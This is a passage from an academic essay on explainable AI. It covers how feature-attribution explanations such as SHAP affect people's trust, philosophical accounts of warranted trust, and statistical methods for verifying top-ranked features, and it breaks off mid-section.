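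Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Even so, participants tended to over-trust the tools, as Jude (2020) notes in a summary of the study. This is a problem for premise 3. Someone who misreads a chart may base her trust on features she has misunderstood, or she may trust the tool mainly because it is well known and its charts look professional. In either case, better scores would not make her trust more accurate.

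### Text written by a language model

One response to misreading is to explain the chart in words. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts, including a LIME explanation of a heart attack risk and a ranking of the features in a credit model. Each text described the type of chart and how to read it, interpreted the example, and ended with its practical use. In August 2026, the 128 online participants saw every chart both with and without its text.

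The text raised people's self-rated understanding of how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01, both on five-point scales. An earlier version of the experiment, run in October 2025 with 63 people and the older model GPT-4o, found slightly larger increases. The increases were largest among people who rarely used explanation tools.

Truss and colleagues argue that the text raised trust mainly by making people feel that they understood. For each one-point rise in people's ratings of their own understanding, their trust rose by about 0.7 points on average. After the researchers accounted for these ratings, the text had almost no further effect on trust. But the same person rated both understanding and trust, so a good general impression could have raised both. The researchers themselves say logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding.

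Their experiment can't rule that out. It did not test whether participants understood the charts, could spot a mistake, or would follow the model's prediction. No participant saw an uninformative text of the same length, so part of the increase could be a placebo effect.

Some of the text may also have raised trust by promoting the system. The researchers had told the language model to include accuracy improvements where available. One text, about a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Anyone who believed this had a reason to trust the system, regardless of where the heatmap pointed. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more to read, so they probably skimmed the text or looked less closely at the chart.

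### When the features themselves make a difference

People's trust in a system depends on what its explanations contain, not only on whether it gives them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier along with explanations of its individual decisions. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had used it and seen its answers.

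This supports premise 3, since people judged the system by what the explanations highlighted. The danger is that they rewarded explanations for being plausible, whether or not they were faithful. A model that relies on odd features will look bad if its explanation is faithful and good if its explanation is false but plausible. A designer can also make such a model look better by leaving out the features that readers would object to. Sometimes readers are right to penalize a model for relying on odd features, as they were with Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier.

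Whether an explanation seems odd depends on what the reader already believes. The job counsellors in Wan and colleagues' study did worst when the explanation listed a college education, the feature on which they disagreed with the model. Among jobseekers whom the model rated as high-risk, listing college raised counsellors' self-rated confidence in their assessments by about 0.17 points on a 1-to-5 scale when they kept the model's assessment, and lowered it by about 0.16 points when they overruled it. Both figures are relative to the effect of explanations that did not mention college.

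The drop in confidence was partly justified. When counsellors overruled the model, including college in the explanation reduced accuracy by about a further 21 percentage points. When they kept the model's assessment, the extra loss was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. However, an explanation can influence which predictions a counsellor overrules, so these comparisons are between different sets of cases.

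The same feature could therefore make counsellors more sure or less sure, depending on what they decided. Wan and colleagues did not measure trust, and they doubt that it would explain such results. They regard trust as a fairly stable attitude, like trust in a friend, whereas a counsellor may accept one prediction and reject the next. On this view, the features in an explanation mainly affect whether someone relies on a particular prediction, and may hardly change their trust in the model as a whole.

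Wan and colleagues point out that drawing attention to disagreements between counsellors and the model could improve decisions when the counsellors have information the model lacks. But the counsellors at this employment service got no feedback on their accuracy, so they couldn't learn whether they or the model was right about graduates.

### When checking is cheap

The best-known evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong) comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). Earlier experiments had often found that explanations did not reduce it, and some researchers concluded that people don't engage with explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people decide whether to engage by weighing the effort of checking the model against what they stand to gain.

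In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. All three affected over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer sufficiently easier than solving the maze alone. People had little reason to use an explanation that was hard to understand.

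This helps explain the placebo results and suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on whether it contains something the reader can test. The people planning meals had no practical way to check whether the salad was the better choice, so they could only trust the app or ignore it. An explanation of a maze, by contrast, can show a route that anyone can follow to see whether it leads to the exit.

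A feature attribution rarely offers such a test. The officer can look up whether the applicant missed those payments, which might expose an error in the data, but not whether the missed payments deserve 14 points, let alone whether the applicant will default. The visible coefficients in the apartment experiments had the same weakness, because people could check the model's arithmetic but not the price. If the scores don't make the prediction easier to check, the maze experiments give no reason to expect the scores to help. A lender could try to reduce over-reliance in another way, such as with an interface that makes officers think before they see the model's answer.

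### Explanations that are partly wrong

An explanation can be wrong about the model even when the prediction is right. In 2024, Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with AI support and gave them correct or incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Experts presumably knew enough about birds to reject some of the incorrect explanations. Such experiments compare a good explanation with a plainly bad one, but real attribution methods are more likely to produce explanations that are partly right.

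In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of explanations by degrees. They measured understanding through forward simulation, in which people predict an AI's answers, so their results do not show how much people trusted it. To keep prior knowledge out of the task, they used meaningless wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, A and B.

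Each line wandered at random over 200 points, and the researchers added a peak or a valley to a stretch of 30 points. A peak made the line class A and a valley made it class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the important stretch by eye. A heatmap showed them where it was, but they had to work out for themselves whether to look for a peak or a valley.

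Because Baer and colleagues had built the lines, they knew exactly which part a correct explanation would highlight. For the less correct explanations, they shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part, along with some of the meaningless part of the line beside it. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of about .500.

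| Correctness of the explanations | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was reliably lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It also fell reliably from 85% to 70%, but not from 70% to 55%. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of .10, or two more mistakes in 20 lines, would be large enough to matter, and they could rule out a drop that large between 70% and 55%. They interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which making an explanation worse has little further effect on accuracy.

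The result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The best estimate is a fall of .066, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017. So the experiment doesn't show whether a slightly wrong explanation is harmless or leads people to make several fewer correct predictions. This is unfortunate for designers, who are more likely to choose between two fairly good methods than between a good one and a bad one.

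The case for a threshold is also weaker than it looks, because a steady decline that stops when people start guessing would produce much the same averages. People at 70% were already close to guessing and could fall only about .044 further, so another drop of .10 was hardly possible. The estimated losses over the two earlier steps were similar, at .066 and .081.

With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people scored at least .80, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Errors in the explanation reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

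Only 14 of the 51 people shown correct explanations could name the right rule afterwards, and 12 of those 14 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a wrong rule and two described none. They may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to put the rule into words, because wavy lines are hard to describe. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described the heatmap but not the line underneath, so they may not have understood what the colours were for.

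### Whether readers notice

Baer and colleagues asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked, but not whether the explanations seemed wrong. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could name the rule. These participants had just had 20 rounds of feedback, which is far more opportunity to discover a bad explanation than a loan applicant gets.

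People's ratings also weren't a reliable guide to who had understood. Ratings correlated modestly with accuracy (.28 to .43) when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly didn't correlate when they weren't. A lender that asks applicants whether its explanations are clear will therefore learn least when the explanations are wrong, which is when it most needs to know.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to feature tables. A loan officer knows something about credit, and would probably notice if "number of accounts" headed the list with 14 points. She would be much less likely to notice if the method had swapped the scores of missed payments and debt ratio, since either order is believable. Prior knowledge lets readers catch only the errors that look implausible, and it can make them reject a correct score that surprises them.

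Premise 3 is therefore only partly right. The features people see affect their judgement of a system and their confidence in particular decisions. But people can also trust a system because it offers an explanation of any kind, and how they interpret a feature depends on their prior beliefs and on how easily they can check it. A direct test would replace the top three scores with wrong but plausible ones, keep the other seven rows unchanged, and record what officers say about the model and how often they follow it.

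The weaker version of the premise still gives designers a reason to get the top scores right, though a different one from the argument from limited attention. Readers often don't notice wrong scores, so a method can keep their trust while misdescribing the model, and someone other than the reader has to check it.

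## What could justify trusting an explanation one cannot fully check

A reader who can't tell a faithful list of reasons from a plausible wrong one may still have good grounds for trusting it, as patients have for trusting blood tests they couldn't repeat themselves. One argument, which we can call the argument from partial inspection, places those grounds in the method that produced the list:

1. A reader inspects only a few entries of an explanation.
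2. Nothing in those entries shows that they were the right ones to list.
3. So if her trust is warranted, it must rest partly on the procedure that selected them.

Unlike premise 3 of the argument from limited attention, this makes no claim about what causes people's trust, only about what could justify it.

### What three reasons leave open

Suppose the lender sends the loan applicant a letter with only the top three rows of the table: missed payments (+14), debt ratio (+11) and short credit history (+6). She wants to lower her estimated risk before she tries to borrow more next year, so she needs to know whether these features really raised it most.

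Limited attention makes her problem worse but doesn't create it. The first premise is true of her however good her memory is, because the lender printed only three rows. It would be almost as true if she had all ten. She could then check that no other printed score was larger and that the scores added up to 27 points, but any ten numbers with that total would pass the second check, and she still wouldn't have inspected the model.

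The second premise needs a qualification, because the entries can show that something is wrong, even though they can't establish that the selection was right. If she has never missed a payment, the first row reveals an error in the lender's data. If the letter also gives the 20% baseline and the 47% prediction, she can work out that the missing rows total −4. But she can't tell whether those rows are all small or include a +20 and a −24, either of which would outrank everything in the letter.

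The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show only that the applicant's grounds for trusting the list must lie outside it. For example, an auditor might recalculate her scores and confirm the three reasons. She could then trust the list because of his check, even if the lender's usual method were poor.

On Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' account, the applicant's trust in the letter is warranted only if the letter's trustworthiness causes it. To be trustworthy, the letter must fulfill a contract, which here might be that these three features moved the applicant's estimate more than any others did. If the lender's software broke and began to print plausible reasons at random, the applicant would trust the letter just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if today's reasons are correct. Her trust could become warranted if an inspector would notice the fault and stop the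 letters, because the applicant would then receive them only while the method worked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust uses "warranted" more broadly, to include "justified" and "well-grounded". Trust in a method can be warranted in this broader sense even if the method's trustworthiness didn't cause it. For example, an applicant who relies on a careful but mistaken audit has good reason to trust a method that doesn't work.

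### Depending on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she couldn't do the research herself, can't judge the expert's evidence and might not understand it. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs are.

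Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. No author could have checked the whole result, but it would be odd to conclude that none had good reason to believe it.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that the dependent person has no evidence. Hardwig thought that even if he were wrong about this, her reasons would still depend on the expert's, and that point matters more for the applicant. She might rely on a regulator, who relies on an auditor, who tested the lender's method. Adding people to this chain still leaves her dependent on others, and the chain is sound only if it reaches someone who has the evidence.

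With feature attributions, the chain of trust might not reach anyone who knows whether the explanation is right. The lender may have bought its attribution software from a company that never tested it on this model. The data scientists who run the software may misread its charts, as many of those in Kaur and colleagues' study did. Hardwig accepts that a careful layperson will sometimes believe a mistaken expert, so the applicant might still be reasonable to trust the lender's letter.

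Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert's view if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. A lender has an interest in giving reasons that discourage complaints, so the applicant can reasonably ask for an independent check. But if two auditors disagree because they simulated missing features differently, then on Hardwig's account the applicant can choose between them only if she can find out which is the better expert.

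### When people stop asking

Even people who could check an explanation can't do so every time. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person no longer questions whether something will do its job. Someone who trusts a rope in this way is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold and to set aside doubts about accepting this. A beginner halfway up a cliff who relies on her rope but keeps worrying about it doesn't yet trust it in this sense. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb.

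Nguyen considers this a reasonable strategy for people with limited mental resources, who have to treat some matters as settled to think about others. A loan officer with forty applications can't stop at each one to ask whether the scores are faithful. Nguyen also replies to philosophers who hold that we can trust only beings capable of betraying us. He points out that people speak of feeling betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own memory. He thinks they feel this way because they had made these things part of how they think and act.

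On this account, a person can ask hard questions before she starts to trust something, but afterwards she resists ordinary reasons for doubt. Lenders should therefore test an explanation method before their officers get used to it. They should also test it on their own model. Nguyen notes that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether it is still sound after the use it has had, whatever its manufacturer intended. Similarly, SHAP's general reputation is weak evidence that a lender's version works on that lender's model.

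Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people keep thinking about a matter while it feels confusing and move on once it feels clear. This saves effort, but a person can feel that something is clear without understanding it. Real understanding makes it easier to sort cases, see connections and produce explanations. A manipulator can design a system of ideas that gives people the same feeling of ease, and the manipulator has an advantage over honest rivals because the ideas needn't be accurate. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use.

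Three short reasons, each with a number beside it, could have this effect on the applicant even if nobody intends it. Nguyen compares such cases to an excellent pastry shop that makes it harder for him to eat healthily, although its owners only want to bake well. A lender that tried several kinds of letter and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints might end up with the clearest letter, whether or not it was the most accurate.

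Nguyen supposes that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop looking further, and says his argument can only make this plausible. Baer and colleagues' experiment fits the idea, since many people who had seen inaccurate heatmaps said they understood the AI. But the experiment didn't test whether feeling that they understood stopped them from looking further. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that the experience of clarity can compel belief. If so, advising applicants to read critically may not protect them.

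### A good record without reasons

A critic could reply that the applicant doesn't need an explanation if the model predicts well. Suppose about 47% of past borrowers with an estimated risk of 47% defaulted, and the model's other estimates were equally accurate. The lender would have good reason to trust the estimate without knowing how the model reached it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares such cases to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Doctors have used it safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although its mechanism is still not fully understood.

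This is a good reason to trust the model, but not the letter, because the predictions can be accurate even if the listed reasons are wrong. Explanations also don't build up a track record in the same way. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so the lender can check its predictions. No later event shows whether missed payments contributed 14 points, so someone has to find out by experimenting on the model.

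A good record is also a limited guide to individual predictions. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept all of an accurate system's advice may perform well, but they are only complying, because they aren't distinguishing good advice from bad. An officer who knows that the model is usually right still doesn't know which estimates to doubt. The record has gaps too, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

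### Verifying outputs instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, want to replace after-the-fact explanations of complex models with verification. Experts in each field would set standard tests, certify how well a system performs under controlled conditions, keep audit trails and challenge its outputs. Other people would rely on those outputs because professionals they already trusted had checked them, much as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists. Developers could still use attribution tools to study their models.

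Part of their case is a logical argument. Let $M_1$ be a complex model and $M_2$ a simpler one that explains it. If $M_2$ matches $M_1$ completely and faithfully, $M_1$ was already understandable and $M_2$ is unnecessary. If it doesn't, people need a third model, $M_3$, to explain how the first two are related. The same question arises about $M_3$, and so on without end.

The second half of this argument is unconvincing, because people can trust a partial account without a further model to explain it, provided they have evidence of how often it is right. Suppose an auditor compared the lender's top three features with an exact calculation for 1,000 applicants and found the same three in 990 cases. The applicant would then have good grounds for trusting her letter, even though it left out most of the model. The first half confuses completeness with faithfulness. "Missed payments raised your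 estimate most" can be true without describing anything else the model does.

The practical case for verification is stronger. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise that an AI system was biased. If readers can't use explanations to catch errors, it makes sense for experts to look for errors directly.

But how much experts can verify depends on the task. A doctor can order a biopsy to check a suspected tumour, whereas nobody can check today whether a borrower will default in two years. A loan officer can compare the 47% with her own estimate, but the comparison verifies little if the lender bought the model because it predicts better than she does. For a single loan, verification mostly means checking the model's overall record. The proposal is also a roadmap, and Afroogh and colleagues report no experiment comparing certified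 systems with explained ones.

Certification also gives the applicant less information she can use. If the lender has put someone else's missed payments in her file, a certificate for the model won't reveal the mistake, but a list of reasons might.

### Experts who check the explanations

Experts could instead verify the explanations themselves. Afroogh and colleagues object that experts who approve an unfaithful explanation produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This criticism is fair when experts judge only whether the reasons make sense. An experienced loan officer would probably approve an explanation that listed missed payments first, whether or not the model had used them.

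A technical auditor with access to the model can do better. The SHAP formula depends on the expected prediction for every possible set of known features. With ten features there are

$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

such sets, so the auditor could calculate all of them for this applicant and check her three reasons exactly. He would still have to choose a way to simulate missing features. His check would therefore show that the lender had calculated what it said it had, and not that this was the only reasonable calculation.

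With 50 features there are more than a million billion sets, so unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, the auditor would have to estimate the scores or test the lender's method on simpler cases. The applicant would then still be trusting a method, but one that somebody had tested. Applicants can therefore avoid relying on the method only where experts can check individual explanations against the model. Elsewhere, the experts' work provides the evidence that the method is good enough.

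### A model small enough to read whole

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Afroogh and colleagues describe one of her examples, in which a method gave almost the same explanation for why an image of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". They also repeat her point that explanations of black boxes are sometimes wrong and that readers won't necessarily know when.

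Suppose the lender replaced its model with a published scorecard. Each missed payment adds 2 points, a debt ratio above 40% adds 3, and a credit history shorter than three years adds 1. The lender rejects anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant with two missed payments, a high debt ratio and a long credit history has 7 points, and can see that lowering the ratio to 40% would bring her down to 4. If she had fewer than 6 points and the lender still rejected her, she would know that it hadn't followed the scorecard. Her reasons come directly from the scorecard, so she doesn't have to rely on a separate explanation method that might select the wrong ones.

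This removes the problem of partial inspection if a small model predicts well enough. That varies by task, so the lender has to compare the two models on its own data. Afroogh and colleagues also say that simple models could be preferable where they perform adequately.

Reading a whole model shows what it does, but not whether it does it well. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the whole two-feature model still failed to correct its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Few applicants would read all of a larger model, such as a weighted sum of a hundred features, even if they could inspect it. The lender would probably send them a few rows again, but this time anyone could check the selection with simple arithmetic.

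### Where the burden falls

How much the applicant has to rely on the explanation method depends partly on what she does with the letter. If she needs to know only whether 47% is a sound estimate, she has to rely on tests of the model, and the lender could leave out the reasons. If she acts on the reasons and nobody checks her particular letter, she has to rely on the explanation method, because a fault could reach her unnoticed. The lender still has to test that method on its own model.

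Institutions matter most when applicants can't judge the tests or when the lender has an interest in the result. An auditor does little to justify the applicant's trust if the lender can dismiss the auditor or if the auditor can't stop faulty letters. When a readable model predicts about as well as a complex one, a lender making serious decisions should have a good reason for choosing the one that needs explaining.

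Where the burden does fall on the method, it has to get the omitted scores right as well as the three printed ones. Short credit history belongs in the letter only if every omitted score is smaller than 6 points in size, and income, at −5, only just meets that condition. A method that is accurate for the three printed scores but inaccurate for the others can't reliably select which three to print.

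## Whether the listed top features are the right ones

A lender's letter that gives three reasons can list the wrong ones because the software drew an unrepresentative random sample. A different explanation method might also have given different reasons. More computation reduces sampling error, but it can't resolve differences between methods.

### Why the scores contain random error

With many features, there are too many sets to calculate SHAP scores exactly, except for models such as decision trees that allow a shortcut. The software therefore usually estimates each score from a sample. In the basic approach, it draws $n$ random sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$ of the other features, with the probabilities that the Shapley formula prescribes, and averages the changes that feature $i$ makes when it joins each set:

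$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_m\cup\{i\})-v(S_m)\bigr].$$

These estimates are right on average, but any single run will be off by some amount. The typical error, called the standard error, is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i$ measures how much the feature's contribution varies from set to set and $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

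The error matters most when two scores are close. In the loan table, short credit history has a score of size 6 and income has one of size 5. Suppose each estimate has an independent, roughly normal standard error of 1 point. The gap between them then averages 1 point and has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$, so the chance that the estimates come out in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.24,$$

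where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If the lender ran the software again on the same application, income would outrank credit history about one time in four. Missed payments and debt ratio, which are 3 points apart, would swap places in fewer than 2% of runs. The applicant's list would therefore usually begin the same way but might end differently, even though nothing about her had changed. (Small changes to her data can alter the list too, but that is a separate problem.)

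### Verifying a ranking

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) show how to check whether a sample was large enough to support a ranking. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 5%. To verify a top-k set, the procedure compares every listed feature with every unlisted one. For each pair, it calculates the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the listed feature's true score were no higher than the unlisted feature's. The set is verified if this probability is at most $\alpha$ for every pair.

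An ordinary test would be too lenient here, because a feature may have made the list only through a lucky estimate. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore calculate the probability only among runs in which the listed feature came out ahead. Suppose credit history and income were truly tied. Whichever came out ahead would lead by at least 1 point in about 48% of runs, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence. When the closest rival is the hardest to rule out, the condition for passing becomes

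$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard errors and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Taking the scores by size, credit history's lead over income gives only 0.71, so the lender can't verify the top-3 set.

The procedure can also verify the order of the features. It compares the top feature with all those below it, moves on to the next feature if every comparison passes, and stops at the first failure. In the loan case, missed payments pass with a value of 2.12 against debt ratio, and debt ratio passes with 3.54 against credit history. Credit history then fails, so the lender can be confident in the first two places but not the third.

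Comparing ten features with each other means testing 45 pairs, and testing many pairs usually calls for a stricter threshold in each test. This procedure doesn't need one, because a feature has to pass all its comparisons, and each extra comparison makes that harder. It also tended to verify more places in the ranking than an earlier method that used stricter thresholds.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried their procedures on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The share of runs with a mistake in the verified features never exceeded the chosen error rate. But on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, even the top feature was unverified in more than a quarter of the cases when the error rate was set at 5%. The median number of verified places was one. An unverified feature may still be the right one, but the sample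 was too small to tell.

The ranking that appeared most often over the 50 runs was treated as the correct one. That is reasonable for checking the order of the SHAP scores, because the estimates are right on average, but it does not test whether the scores describe the model well. The theory also assumes independent errors. Some estimators violate this assumption, although the error rates stayed within their limits for those estimators too.

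### Spending the samples where they matter

A lender whose list fails the test might keep adding samples and testing again until it passes. This would break the guarantee, because with enough attempts a lucky batch could pass even if the order were wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP avoids the problem by discarding the samples for the two features it couldn't separate and drawing new ones. It estimates how many each feature needs:

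$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2).$$

Suppose the standard errors of 1 point in the loan case came from 100 samples per feature, so that $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are both 100. At an error rate of 10%, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.645, and credit history and income each need about 541 new samples. The missed-payments feature needs no samples beyond its original 100. In one census case, StableSHAP also used only the first 100 samples for marital status, because that feature led by a wide margin.

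This saving isn't available with KernelSHAP, a common estimator, because it fits all the scores together by regression and can't resample two features alone. For such methods, Goldwasser and Hooker offer a test that stays valid however often the lender repeats it. But the test is conservative, and although it verified top-5 sets, it mostly failed to verify the order of the features within them.

The formula also shows that near-ties require many more samples. If the two scores were 0.1 points apart instead of 1, the lender would need a hundred times as many, or about 54,000 for each feature. An exact tie would pass only by mistake. The extra precision would do little for an applicant, because it hardly matters to her which of two almost equal reasons gets the last place on the list.

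Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), at the bank J.P. Morgan, allow for this in *SHAP@k*. They wanted to find the main reasons for refusing credit, which US law requires lenders to give. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature on the list then has a true score of at least

$$\phi_k-\varepsilon,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the true $k$-th highest score. In the loan case, a tolerance of half a point would keep income out of the top three, whereas a tolerance of one point would let it replace credit history.

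The method puts a confidence interval around each estimate. It finds the listed feature whose interval reaches lowest and the unlisted feature whose interval reaches highest. If the unlisted feature's upper end exceeds the listed feature's lower end by more than $\varepsilon$, the method samples both features again; otherwise it stops. Features far from the boundary can keep wide intervals, because their exact scores don't affect which features are listed.

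Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on four credit datasets, looking for the top four reasons behind each negative prediction. On German Credit, the method needed an average of 27,982 model evaluations, compared with 397,607 for a method that narrowed every interval. Across datasets and estimators, it reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of 1.2 to 14.2. It returns an unordered set, but the researchers suggest running it for $k=1$, then $k=2$ and so on to recover the ranking.

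Goldwasser and Hooker object that SHAP@k can include features that don't belong in the true top-k set. They are right, but I think SHAP@k's tolerance suits a credit letter better than a strict guarantee, provided the lender sets it small enough that a swap wouldn't mislead anyone. The strict guarantee is better when the order matters, for example if the applicant will work on the first reason before the others.

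SHAP@k also ranks features by how far they push towards refusal, whereas the loan table ranks them by absolute size. Income counted in the applicant's favour, so it is left off a list of reasons for refusal. The feature with the score closest to credit history's is then short employment, at +4, and the two have about an 8% chance of swapping places. The same scores with the same errors can therefore give a more reliable list when the question is narrower.

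### Later ways to separate close features

Estimating every score accurately is not the same task as finding the top few. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) make this point in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*. Their method draws one set of features and measures what each feature contributes to that same set. If a set happens to make all contributions look large, the error affects both rivals and partly cancels when one subtracts their scores. The variance of the difference is

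$$\sigma_{i,j}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i,j},$$

where the last term measures how far the two contributions rise and fall together. If the errors for credit history and income had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a reversal would fall from 24% to 16%, although neither score would be any more accurate on its own. Kolpaczki and colleagues expect such positive correlations but haven't proved that they occur in every model. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all the scores best were not always the best at finding the top few.

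Another option is to report a partial ranking. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each feature a range of scores and ranks one feature above another only when their ranges don't overlap. Two features with overlapping ranges can share a tier above a third. The lender could then tell the applicant that missed payments and debt ratio come first, and that credit history and income follow in an uncertain order.

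### When methods disagree

Even perfectly estimated scores can give different lists if they come from different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their feature agreement is the fraction of features that two top-k lists share. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only the features that appear in the same position on both lists. Suppose two methods explain the same loan estimate:

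| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Missed payments |
| 2 | Debt ratio | Income |
| 3 | Short credit history | Debt ratio |
| 4 | Income | Savings |

The two lists share three of their four features, so feature agreement is 3/4. Only missed payments is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/4. Krishna and colleagues also measured whether shared features had the same sign, since one method might count income in the applicant's favor and another against her.

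The comparison covered LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature. It used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, to keep sampling error from affecting the results. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has only seven features, so its Shapley values were calculated exactly.

The methods still disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has more features. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85.

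Feature agreement on COMPAS would be high even by chance, because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would have an average agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Rank agreement, which also requires shared features to be in the same position, is more informative here because random lists would average only 1/7, or 0.14.

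Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the lender's model raises the predicted risk by the same amount for anyone with three or more missed payments. For an applicant with six, SHAP may give missed payments a large score, because most applicants have fewer than three. A gradient method gives them a score of zero, because one more or one fewer would not change the predicted risk. Both scores are correct, but the applicant needs to know what each one measures.

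Agreement between methods does not prove that they are accurate either, because some methods do similar calculations. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case, consistently agreed with the plain gradient. A lender that took a vote among six methods would in effect count some of them twice.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information they relied on, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. This supports the claim, at least for professionals, that readers concentrate on the top of the list, though their lists had more than three features.

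In a separate study, 25 academics and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. The figure was only 7.0% for a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition again favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

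The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but its abstract doesn't convey that this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The answers show that some practitioners lack a good procedure, but the sample is too small to establish how common the problem is.

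### A certain ranking can still mislead

A verified ranking is certain only about the method's own scores. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages a language model should read, separates two sources of error:

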